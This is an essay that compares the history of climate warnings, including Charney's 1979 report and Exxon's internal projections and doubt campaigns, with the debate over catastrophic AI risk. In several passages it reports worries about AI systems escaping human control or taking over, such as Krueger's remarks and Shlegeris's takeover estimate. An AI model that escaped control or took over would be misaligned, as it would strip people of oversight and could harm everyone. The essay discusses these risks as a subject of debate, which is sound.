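# Climate change as an analogy in the debate over AI risk

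## What climate scientists warned of, and who argues over AI risk

People on both sides of the debate over AI risk compare it with climate change. In May 2023 Bill McKibben, an American environmentalist whose 1989 book *The End of Nature* was an early warning about global warming, told the Associated Press that the world had failed to heed climate warnings 35 years earlier and would be smart to think AI through in time. In 2026 The Dossier, an American newsletter, ran an essay with the opposite lesson, titled "The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom".

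McKibben is an advocate, meaning someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and wants action on it now. Skeptics doubt that AI poses such a risk, or that the evidence for it justifies the action advocates want. Both comparisons depend on what climate scientists predicted and when. The climate record includes both sound calculations and predictions whose dates proved wrong, and telling them apart takes some history.

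### A century of climate science

Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives the energy off again as infrared radiation. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and a few other gases absorb part of that radiation and send some of it back down. This greenhouse effect keeps the surface warmer than it would be without an atmosphere. The American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), part of an online history of the subject, traces the idea to Joseph Fourier in the 1820s. Eunice Newton Foote, an American painter and amateur scientist, found in 1856 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall identified several gases that do so, without having heard of her work.

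In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, who wanted to explain the ice ages, calculated that halving the carbon dioxide in the air would cool Europe by 4 to 5°C and that doubling it would warm the Earth by about 5 to 6°C. He did not mean this as a warning. At the rate at which industry burned fuel in 1896, he expected the doubling to take about three thousand years, and a few degrees of warming did not seem like a bad prospect in Sweden.

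Other scientists soon decided that Arrhenius was wrong. Knut Ångström, another Swede, had an assistant pass infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide and then remove a third of the gas. The amount getting through barely changed. Ångström concluded in 1900 that a trace of the gas already absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would have almost no effect. Water vapour also seemed to block the same wavelengths. The mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single slab. The planet's temperature depends on the thin upper air from which radiation escapes to space. More carbon dioxide there moves the point of escape higher, where the air is colder and radiates less, so the surface has to warm until outgoing energy matches incoming energy. Arrhenius argued part of this in reply, but hardly anyone noticed. As late as 1951, the American Meteorological Society's *Compendium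 of Meteorology* stated that scientists had abandoned his idea.

For half a century, most specialists believed they had refuted the carbon dioxide theory. A few people still defended it, most notably the English engineer Guy Stewart Callendar, but neither he nor Arrhenius thought a warmer world would be bad, and nobody had raised an alarm for others to ignore.

Physicists overturned the refutation in the 1950s, using better instruments and the first digital computers. They found that the absorption bands, which had looked solid, were clusters of narrow lines with gaps between them, and in 1956 Gilbert Plass calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3 to 4°C of warming. Most scientists still expected the oceans to absorb the extra gas, but Roger Revelle, an oceanographer in California, worked out that the chemistry of seawater lets the surface layer take up barely a tenth of what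 a naive calculation had suggested. Charles David Keeling, whom Revelle and his colleague Hans Suess hired, began measuring carbon dioxide in the air in 1958, in Antarctica and on the Mauna Loa volcano in Hawaii, and by 1960 he had reported a rise. Plass and Revelle both expected the warming to stand out from natural variations in the weather around the end of the century.

In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far to trust predictions of warming from carbon dioxide. Nine scientists led by Jule Charney, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met for five days that July. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the globe by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. They looked for any physical effect that could make the warming negligible and found none. They also thought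 the oceans might absorb enough heat to hide the warming for decades, so it might not become visible until considerable change was inevitable.

Charney's group reached its conclusion from physics and two decades of carbon dioxide measurements, before anyone could point to the damage. According to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science*, temperature records going back to the 1880s did not yet show a definite trend, and modellers had hardly checked their quite primitive models against observation.

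The warning became front-page news in the summer of 1988. James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time in the history of instrumental measurement. He also said that scientists could link the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence" (Hansen 1988, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*). The Associated Press reported that he saw only a 1 percent chance of being wrong about the cause, and that he declined to blame that year's drought and heat wave on the greenhouse effect. The environmental magazine Grist cites surveys in which 68 percent of respondents had heard of the greenhouse effect in the months after the hearing, up from 38 percent in 1981, and counts 32 climate-related bills in Congress by the end of the year. It is therefore too strong to say that the warning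 was ignored in 1988, and the dispute is over what governments did afterwards.

Also in 1988, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where scientists assess the published research for governments. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. The announcement that climate scientists had unequivocally detected global warming came in 2001, about when Plass and Revelle had expected it.

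### Forcing, sensitivity, tipping points and dates

Climate scientists estimate the effect of carbon dioxide in stages, some more certain than others. Radiative forcing is the change a factor causes in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. Charney's group estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre. They trusted the figure to within 25 percent because physicists had tested the methods behind it against laboratory measurements.

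Climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, is harder to estimate than the forcing because the forcing sets off other changes. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds may add to the warming or reduce it. These feedbacks account for most of the spread in the 1979 estimate of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with very little coming from uncertainty about the forcing.

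A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate system changes in a way that sustains itself or is hard to reverse. The usual example is an ice sheet. As its surface melts, it sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. The blogger Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, compares tipping points to the moment when AI systems start to improve themselves and progress takes off. The parallel is fair but limited, because Charney's 3°C estimate did not depend on any tipping point, whereas many arguments for AI catastrophe depend heavily on a takeoff of this kind. Advocates who use the parallel are comparing their central worry to one that climate scientists could leave out and still have a serious warning.

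For the skeptics' case, the most important distinction is between a projection and a prediction of disaster by a set date. A projection is a calculation of what follows if given conditions hold. Charney and colleagues expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2030 if the use of fossil fuels kept growing by 4 percent a year. At 2 percent growth, the doubling would come 15 to 20 years later, and with constant use it would come well into the twenty-second century. Carbon dioxide is still far short of double, but this does not refute the projection, because fuel use has since grown much more slowly than 4 percent a year.

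A dated doomsday is a public claim that a catastrophe, or the last chance to avert it, will come by a stated year. Without its "if", Charney's sentence would become "carbon dioxide will double by 2030", which is close to a dated doomsday. But anyone can excuse a failed forecast by claiming afterwards that it depended on an unstated condition, so a condition is a fair defence only if the forecaster stated it beforehand in terms that others can check. A date does not in itself make a prediction bad. Plass and Revelle gave one for something measurable and were right.

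### The 2023 statement and the people around it

Advocates mean different things by a catastrophe from AI. The most extreme is human extinction, and the lasting loss of human control over AI systems is nearly as extreme. People might also deliberately use AI to do enormous harm. David Krueger, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge, told O'Brien that he saw many ways for things to go badly, and that the most controversial was extinction through systems that get out of control. He said such systems would not need to be conscious or set their own goals.

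The best-known text is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". It does not mention climate change, although McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock signed it. The organisers took their comparisons mostly from the atom bomb. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for conversations like those nuclear scientists had before they built the bomb, and said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The nuclear comparison has an obvious appeal for campaigners, because governments took that danger seriously and mostly handled climate change badly.

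Hendrycks told O'Brien that he had kept the 2023 statement short so that scientists who disagreed about the most likely risks and the best remedies could all sign. Its signatories agreed on a priority, whereas the nine scientists behind Charney's 1979 report agreed on a mechanism and a number with an error range. The signatures are evidence that many informed people were worried, but they give much less information about why, or how much.

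Those informed people included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, who had done much to create the field. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic ran the companies building the most advanced systems. McKibben and others came from outside the field, with experience of other dangers. Since then, some warnings have come from employees. Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, accused the firm of rushing towards an AI that would be far more capable than people and could keep improving itself.

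Skeptics have less in common. Some doubt the danger itself. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, acknowledged that a risk of extinction might exist but remained skeptical, and feared a moral panic that would lead to poor policy. Others want attention on present harms. The computational linguist Emily Bender wanted people to focus on the "real harms" that corporations do in the name of AI, not on Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Like-minded critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* included among those harms AI's consumption of resources, which they said is "fueling climate collapse". Still others distrust the people who issue the warnings and suspect that talk of extinction advertises AI products. A climate reporter, in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building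 a God*, likened AI firms' proposals for regulation to oil companies' climate pledges.

The Dossier rejects both the climate alarm and the AI one, as does the Canadian commentator Robson in *Artificial insinuations*. A person's view of one warning is a poor guide to their view of the other. In *Our house is on fire*, published in the Indian newspaper Mint, Bhattacharya and Bera called the odds quoted for an AI catastrophe mathematically unscientific. They took those odds seriously anyway, but still feared climate change more.

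### What an analogy can settle

The similarities between the responses to climate change and AI risk don't show that the warning about AI is sound. Climate scientists gave a warning that proved sound, while rich companies had reasons to play it down and governments were slow to act. An advocate might infer that AI scientists' warning is sound too, because companies again have money at stake and governments are again slow to act. But those similarities aren't what made the climate warning sound. Charney's group was right about warming because its account of radiation and feedbacks was right, not because oil companies stood to profit. An advocate who wants the AI warning to be as credible as climate science has to support it as well as the physics supported the climate warning.

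The skeptics' version of the analogy has the same gap. If activists predicted an ice-free Arctic by a certain year and were wrong, that has no bearing on whether people can keep control of a powerful AI system. It does bear on how far to trust people who make such predictions, which is a smaller but useful point.

Analogies still have legitimate uses. A single counterexample can refute a general rule, so the 1979 climate warning is a good reply to anyone who says that a danger nobody can see yet is not worth acting on. A past case can also offer practical lessons about how institutions treat warnings, and McKibben's remark is mostly of this sort. He was talking about how to behave when a warning arrives, and left open whether the warning about AI is true.

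Skeptics often use a broader form of the argument, which replaces the single earlier case with a reference class, meaning a set of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is to turn out the same way. The choice of set can decide the answer before anyone has looked at an AI system. If AI warnings are classed with public predictions of the end of the world, the success rate is zero, but it could hardly be otherwise, since nobody would be left to record a success. The climate record makes AI warnings look strong if they are classed instead with scientific panels' findings on a measured physical trend. The nuclear scientists cited by the Center for AI Safety give a mixed result. They were right that the bomb was possible, but the nuclear war that people feared has not happened.

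The carbon dioxide theory shows how unreliable the method is. A careful meteorologist asked to classify it in 1951 would have put it with the discarded hypotheses, and the textbooks of the time would have supported that choice. A fairer way is to sort warnings by features that an observer could have checked at the time: whether anyone was measuring the thing that was supposed to be growing, whether a tested theory connected it to the harm, whether any harm was visible, and whether experts who had worked separately agreed. In 1979 climate scientists had Keeling's measurements, radiation physics that had passed laboratory tests, and a series of earlier studies pointing the same way, but their models were crude and no harm was visible yet.

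## The advocates' argument from ignored warnings

McKibben's remark to the Associated Press is the short form of an argument that many advocates make. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. Scientists warned early about global warming.
2. Their warning was sound.
3. Governments delayed, and the delay made the problem harder to solve.
4. AI experts are giving an early warning now.
5. So governments should act on it before the proof is complete.

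Climate scientists' early warnings were right, as the advocates say. But their conclusion about AI follows only if early expert warnings are usually sound, or this particular one is, and if delaying action on AI would do as much harm as delaying action on carbon dioxide did.

### Who makes it, and in what words

McKibben has made the comparison for longer than most. O'Brien noted that McKibben had warned about AI in a book some twenty years before he signed the 2023 statement. He returned to the subject in *Falter* (2019), and told The Christian Century that the questions about AI and genetic engineering "feel much like the ones that emerged about climate change 30 years ago". In Sierra's *Bill McKibben Talks About “Falter”*, he said that people hadn't done very much about climate change in those thirty years, and that it had meanwhile gone from an abstract threat to a daily reality.

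Three days after the 2023 statement, The Bradford Era's editorial *Time to keep AI in check now* (2023) blamed some of the world's major threats on policymakers who had not listened to scientists about nuclear weapons and climate change. Hassabis told the Guardian that the world must treat AI risk as seriously as the climate crisis and must not delay its response, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*.

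The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, keeps the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. In January 2026 its board moved the clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest ever. In *It Is 85 Seconds To Midnight* (2026), the board complained that the major powers had not heeded its warning a year earlier that any delay would raise the probability of catastrophe. It named AI alongside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. The Dossier, which quotes the Bulletin's writers to mock them, reports that they have also drawn the lesson directly from the world's "collective failure to heed climate warnings". The clock adds no evidence of its own, because the board sets it each year by judgement.

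Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, compared the response to AI with the film *Don't Look Up* (2021) in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). In the film, astronomers find a comet on course to hit the Earth and cannot get politicians or the media to care. Tegmark wrote that the film was a satire of the response to climate change but an even better parody of the response to AI. He then recast the replies he usually hears as those of people denying the threat of an approaching asteroid: there is no asteroid, it won't hit for a long time, talking about it distracts from more pressing problems, and it is too valuable to deflect.

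The piece is funny, but viewers of the film know that the comet is real, so anyone who doubts it looks foolish. With AI, the dispute is mostly over whether the danger is real. Tegmark does offer reasons to think it is. One is an old argument by the mathematician I. J. Good that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and so leave people far behind. Another is a survey in which, by Tegmark's account, half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction. These reasons have to be judged apart from the film. Astronomers who gave an asteroid a 10 percent chance of hitting would have calculated it from a measured orbit with a known error. The researchers were giving their judgement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a remark about people who offer such odds: "They're just giving you their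 gut feeling."

### A case chosen because it came true

People cite the climate warning because it proved right, so it is a poor guide to how often such warnings prove right. Suppose, for illustration, that experts gave early warning of a global danger twenty times in the past century. If fifteen of those warnings were right, an early warning from experts is strong evidence of danger, but if only two were, it is weak evidence. Climate change would be among the correct warnings in either case, so citing it doesn't help us work out which case is true.

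Adding more cases does not strengthen the argument if advocates choose them in the same way. The Bradford Era added nuclear weapons. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's commentary on AI governance, *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, draws on an early internet worm and Covid-19, two disasters for which institutions were unprepared. In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, the campaign group PauseAI recalls Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who fought to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Such collections include dangers because they came true and leave out the warnings that came to nothing.

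To its credit, PauseAI concedes that many people have predicted the end of the world and that all of them have been wrong so far. It also advises its supporters to be patient with anyone who thinks the AI warning comes from another doomsday cult. Skeptics argue mainly from these failed predictions, and they choose their cases selectively, as the advocates do.

A list of ignored warnings also leaves out the ones that governments heeded. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. The worst never happened, so the case makes a duller story than climate change. But it is better evidence for what advocates want to show, because acting on the warning worked.

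### What delay costs

Governments did respond to the warnings about climate change. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* lists the first World Climate Conference in 1979, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, the Paris Agreement in 2015, and solar power that is now cheaper than coal. Scientists once expected as much as 4°C of warming above pre-industrial levels and now expect about 2.6°C on current policies, according to the journalist Chico Harlan in *Has AI Overtaken Climate Change in Threatening Humanity with Extinction?*, an article published in Arabic in 2026. Harlan gives the annual climate conferences some of the credit, but it is hard to tell how much they deserve, since cheap solar panels would have cut emissions anyway.

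Some advocates also use climate change as an example of a danger that governments take seriously. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, contrasted the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars of climate spending with a handful of underfunded AI safety institutes. It called the climate effort inadequate, but enormous next to what exists for loss of control over AI. This is consistent with using climate change as an example of ignored warnings, because the world did respond, but late, and the delay did harm.

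Delaying emissions cuts leaves less time to make them, because much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. Warming roughly follows the total ever emitted, so any limit on warming implies a limit on that total. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, they add up to half of what they would have been at the starting rate, so the decline can take twice as long as the remaining allowance would last at that rate. With twenty years' worth of current emissions left, the decline can take forty years. If everyone first waits ten years at the current rate, only ten years' worth remains and the decline must finish in twenty. Each year of waiting therefore shortens the transition by two years. McKibben made the same point when he told The Christian Century that the planet would run on sun and wind in fifty years anyway, but that it would be broken by then if the change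 took that long.

Delay can also make a society miss its last chance to prevent harm long before anyone notices the harm. The Atlantic overturning current, which carries warm water towards Europe, may have a tipping point of this kind. Slashdot's *Collapse of Critical Atlantic Current Is No Longer Low-Likelihood, Study Finds* relays a press report on a study of climate models run to 2300 and 2500. The study found that a shutdown is likely to become inevitable within a few decades, although the collapse itself may come 50 to 100 years after that. The current collapsed in 70 percent of the model runs with rising emissions, 37 percent with intermediate emissions and 25 percent with low ones, though the odds for the real ocean could be different.

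The argument that delay makes the problem worse applies to AI only if something grows with each year of inaction, is hard to remove, and brings the harm closer. Burning coal for a year adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, but ordinary use of AI has no similar effect, since answering questions for a year does not make a chatbot harder to control.

Know-how fits the analogy better, because nobody can take back a method once researchers have published it, or a trained model once thousands of people have downloaded it. In Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an energy policy researcher doubts that a superintelligent AI could be contained again once released. Dependence on AI might also accumulate. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described to Harlan a gradual disaster in which people automate more and more until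 everything runs by itself, and then something goes wrong.

eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel found that the length of the tasks AI agents can handle alone doubles roughly every four to seven months. Tegmark complains that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the knowledge of how to keep them aligned with human interests. If he is right, that is a reason to hurry. But the gap can close again if safety research speeds up, whereas much of the carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 is still warming the planet.

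Delay would also do harm in a different way if the danger lies in the most capable system that anyone has built. Every extra fraction of a degree of warming does some damage, whereas waiting to act on AI would do little harm until somebody built a system that people could not control, and then they might lose everything. An unknown deadline can be an even better reason to act early than a slow accumulation, but only for someone who already believes the deadline exists. Nobody had to take the accumulation of carbon dioxide on trust, because Keeling was measuring it.

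Not all advocates think there is a single deadline. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, describes how the movement treated 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain hastily that they hadn't lost. The writer suspects that AI will not become dangerous overnight either. If so, AI is more like climate change and delay does some harm at every stage, but it is harder to argue that everything depends on acting before a particular system arrives.

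Timing is one clear difference that favours the advocates. The Resources essay puts the greatest climate risks decades or centuries away, but the AI catastrophes that some experts describe within several years. After Charney's report, climate scientists had decades to watch the warming emerge from the temperature record. Nobody will have that long with AI if the warnings are right about timing, and if they are wrong, that will become clear fairly soon.

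### "Just stop burning carbon"

In May 2023, days after announcing that he had left Google's parent company so that he could speak freely, Hinton said that AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change. He called climate change a huge risk too, but said its remedy was easy to name: "you just stop burning carbon." With AI, he said, "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Reuters, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023).

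Hinton's contrast between climate change and AI is a little too neat. In 1979 it was easy to say that people should stop burning carbon but nearly impossible to do it, because cheap alternatives didn't exist. It is just as easy to say that people should stop building more powerful AI systems. In the same interview, Hinton rejected even a pause in research as "utterly unrealistic", but by that standard the climate remedy was unrealistic in 1979 too.

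An important difference remains. People know roughly how much cutting a tonne of emissions helps, but nobody can say how far a given safety rule lowers the chance of losing control of an AI system.

Some specialists think the remedies are clearer than Hinton suggested. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who used to think that solving the problem would take fundamental new insights. He now thinks researchers know of about 40 measures, none of which seem that hard, and that carrying them out would probably remove much of the problem. Dahlgren also reports that Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40 percent. These views are consistent if he doubts that companies will carry out the measures, and anyone who has worked on climate policy would be familiar with known remedies going unused.

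If Hinton is right, his contrast supports early research but is much less helpful to anyone who wants strict, specific rules now. Research on an unknown remedy can take decades, so it should start early, and Hinton himself concluded that people ought to be "working very hard right now" on finding out what to do. A carbon tax in 1990 would have reduced emissions whether the true climate sensitivity was 2°C or 4°C. Lawmakers have no AI rule that they can count on in the same way, and an early guess might burden the wrong systems for years. A pause is a middle option that could give researchers more time, but it would have its own drawbacks, and as Tegmark wrote, "No player can pause alone." Governments faced the same difficulty in cutting emissions.

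### What the climate case refutes

Advocates can try to make their case without estimating the probability of catastrophe. The Resources essay borrows from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued in 2014 that climate risks were uncertain enough, and possibly catastrophic enough, to justify strong policy even if the worst outcomes were unlikely. His reasoning is that when the odds of extreme losses shrink only slowly as the losses grow, those rare cases can outweigh all the likely ones in a sensible calculation. The essay applies this reasoning to AI, and its author says he does not know how likely the catastrophes are.

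But the argument still depends on the probability of catastrophe. PauseAI reckons that a 1 percent chance of losing 8 billion people should weigh as much as the certain death of 80 million. If the chance were one in a million, the same calculation would give 8,000 deaths, which is serious but competes with ordinary policy problems. Climate scientists could base such a calculation on a range of warming estimates from physics. AI has no comparable estimate, and the history of climate change cannot supply one.

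The climate analogy can refute the claim that a danger must be small because it has not yet caused harm. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Someone who concludes from this alone that there is nothing to worry about makes the same mistake as anyone who dismissed Charney's report in 1979 because no harm was visible yet.

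Many skeptics don't dismiss AI risk just because nothing terrible has happened yet. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) called it spurious to claim that an apocalypse is imminent from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They thought the industry's reckless expansion in the race to build AGI was the bigger threat. Reminding them that climate scientists were right wouldn't answer their objection, which is to the case for an AI catastrophe itself. People who put the odds of such a catastrophe at zero because nothing terrible has happened yet should raise them, but those who arrived at 2 percent, or 30, for other reasons have no cause to change their estimate.

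## The comparison with fossil-fuel denial

Besides complaining that governments were slow to act on climate science, some advocates point to the campaign that oil companies paid for to make the science look doubtful. They see something similar in the doubts about AI risk, or expect to see it soon.

The comparison returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Days later, in Heatmap's *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026), the climate journalist Robinson Meyer told a similar story about Exxon in the late 1970s and 1980s. The company was hugely successful and its products were in wide demand, but one of its researchers became convinced that they threatened humanity and tried to tell the executives. Exxon's scientists concluded that burning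 fossil fuels could have "potentially catastrophic" effects, and its executives later ran a campaign to persuade the public that the science was unsettled.

### What Exxon's scientists told Exxon

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, briefed the company's management committee. According to *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023), he showed the committee a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. A year later he told a wider audience at Exxon that, by independent researchers' estimates, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the globe by 2 to 3°C and the poles by as much as 10°C. He said some countries would benefit and others would lose much or all of their farm output. Inside Climate News, which published much of this record in 2015, reports that his talks also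 reflected scientists' uncertainty about the details.

Exxon responded by doing research. In an internal letter in 1978, the scientist Henry Shaw proposed putting instruments on a tanker sailing between the Persian Gulf, Aruba and Houston to measure how fast the ocean was absorbing carbon dioxide. He also wanted to analyse about a hundred bottles of old wine, probably from a single French chateau, because the carbon in each vintage would help show how much of the extra carbon dioxide in the air came from fossil fuels and how much from cleared forests. Shaw argued that Exxon needed a scientific team good enough to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". He added that the work would be good for public relations.

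On 2 September 1982, Roger Cohen, who directed Exxon's Theoretical and Mathematical Sciences Laboratory, wrote in a memo that a "clear scientific consensus" had emerged that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 3.0°C, give or take 1.5°C. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models* quotes the memo. Charney's panel had reached the same figure three years earlier. Cohen expected the doubling in the second half of the twenty-first century and the first unmistakable warming around 2000. Climate Files' *1982 Exxon Memo Summarizing Climate Modeling and CO2 Greenhouse Effect Research* lists seven other people at Exxon who received the memo.

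Cohen acknowledged that nobody had yet measured a change in the climate, that even the best models were not fully realistic, and that a few scientists rejected the consensus. He thought one of the most serious objections came from Reginald Newell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Newell had noticed that the temperature of equatorial waters had barely changed over hundreds of millions of years. He argued that extra heat there mostly evaporates water instead of warming it, which might make greenhouse warming much smaller than the models suggested. Cohen's group put the mechanism into a simple climate model. The mechanism limited warming near the equator, but the poles warmed more to compensate, and the global average stayed within the consensus range. The group planned to publish the result.

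### How good the forecasts were

Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some lawsuits against oil companies, so their reading of ExxonMobil's motives calls for some caution. Their calculations are easier to trust because they use published temperatures and public documents. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists, and found 16 projections of future temperature in 12 of these documents. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

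For each projection, Supran and colleagues fitted a straight line to the forecast temperatures from the year of publication to 2019, or to the last forecast year if that came earlier, and compared its slope with that of a line fitted to the measured temperatures. A projection passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the slopes included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed (63 percent). Some documents gave several projections for different emissions, and when the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed (83 percent). The often-quoted "63 to 83 percent" is therefore the share of projections that were consistent with later warming, not the accuracy of each forecast.

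The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. The average for academic and government models was 0.19°C.

To separate errors in the physics from wrong guesses about fuel use, Supran and colleagues also compared warming with radiative forcing. When a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, they estimated the forcing as

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

where C₀ is the concentration at the start of the projection, C is the later concentration, and ΔF is in watts per square metre. They then calculated how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

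implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of CO2. On this test, three-quarters of the projections were consistent with observations, however the researchers counted them.

Wide error bars make both tests easier to pass. A third measure, the skill score, is stricter. A forecast that matches the observations perfectly scores 100 percent, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The 16 projections averaged 67 percent, about the same as those of independent scientists. The best, from 1985, scored 99 percent. The earliest, from 1977, overestimated the warming and scored only 22 percent, and on the measure that allows for forcing it did worse than assuming no warming.

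A news report on the study, *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, quotes a reply that ExxonMobil's understanding "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community". This is a weak defence, since by 1982 that community had reached the consensus that Cohen described.

### Doubt as a strategy

Organised doubt is a paid or coordinated effort to make the public think a scientific question is less settled than it is. The historians Naomi Oreskes, one of Supran's co-authors, and Erik Conway trace it in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In their account, tobacco companies developed the method in the 1950s to protect cigarettes, and a handful of physicists with distinguished Cold War careers later helped apply it to acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. They did not need to win the scientific argument, because governments had a reason to wait as long as the question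 looked open.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, traces the method to a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where cigarette executives decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. This was clever because scientists ask for more research all the time.

Supran (2024) quoted similar plans from the energy industry in testimony to a US Senate committee, *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*. An Exxon strategy of 1988–89 was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1991 coal and electricity companies aimed to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". A 1998 plan, which Exxon, Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute helped to write, defined victory as the point when ordinary citizens and the media recognised uncertainties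 in climate science.

In 2000 an ExxonMobil newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science" claimed that scientists could not attribute the recent warming to people. The IPCC had found a "discernible human influence" on the climate five years earlier, in a report to which the company's own chief climate scientist had contributed. As late as 2015 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. In 1982 Exxon had projected a difference of 1.3°C, or about 3°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, the same as Cohen's consensus figure.

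Exxon's scientists had been uncertain too, but about how much the world would warm. In public the company said it was uncertain whether people were warming the world at all. Supran and colleagues found no company scientist who suggested that human-caused warming would not occur.

The record is less damning for Mobil, which was a separate company until it merged with Exxon in 1999. Its staff had been less definite than Cohen. A 1983 Mobil status report called the greenhouse effect an issue with "considerable scientific uncertainty" and recommended following the research. Mobil bought advertising space in The New York Times in 1997 to question the alarm over climate change, but no one has shown that this contradicted a memo like Cohen's in its own files. This does not excuse ExxonMobil's conduct after the merger.

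Robson replied to Meyer that the campaign amounted to a few full-page advertisements in the 1990s, most of which merely asked for proof before the country wrecked its economy. He added that scientists, politicians and journalists had talked about a climate crisis non-stop for thirty years, so any plot to hide it had failed. He called the idea paranoid and compared it with an 1892 party platform that warned of a vast conspiracy against mankind.

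Robson is right that nobody kept climate change secret, but the documents describe an effort to make the science look unsettled, which is compatible with constant discussion and even benefits from it. Robson also understates the scale of this effort. Supran counts at least 45 advertisements and other public statements between 1996 and 2017 in which Mobil and ExxonMobil contradicted mainstream science, and $39 million that ExxonMobil gave between 1992 and 2017 to 73 organisations that denied climate science.

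It is harder to show how much difference the money made. Cutting emissions was expensive, and many voters would have resisted it anyway. There is some evidence of industry influence. The US State Department told the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, that President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol partly because of the group's input.

### From oil to superintelligence

Researchers asked whether AI would get the same treatment long before Coxon resigned. In 2018 Baum presented two papers on the subject in the *October Newsletter* of his Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. In the first, "Superintelligence skepticism as a political tool", he distinguished skepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) that seeks better understanding from skepticism that serves another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He took no position on whether the danger was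 real, but he thought companies were likely enough to use skepticism politically that the possibility was worth studying. Large corporations were developing the technology, regulation could threaten their profits, and doubts about a machine that nobody has built can last a long time.

Baum found only hints of this in 2018. Skeptics weren't running advertising campaigns and mostly didn't attack worried scholars. Some academics played down talk of superintelligence, possibly because earlier hype about AI had ended in funding cuts. Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had both dismissed the danger, and their companies might face regulation. But of 45 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed the risks.

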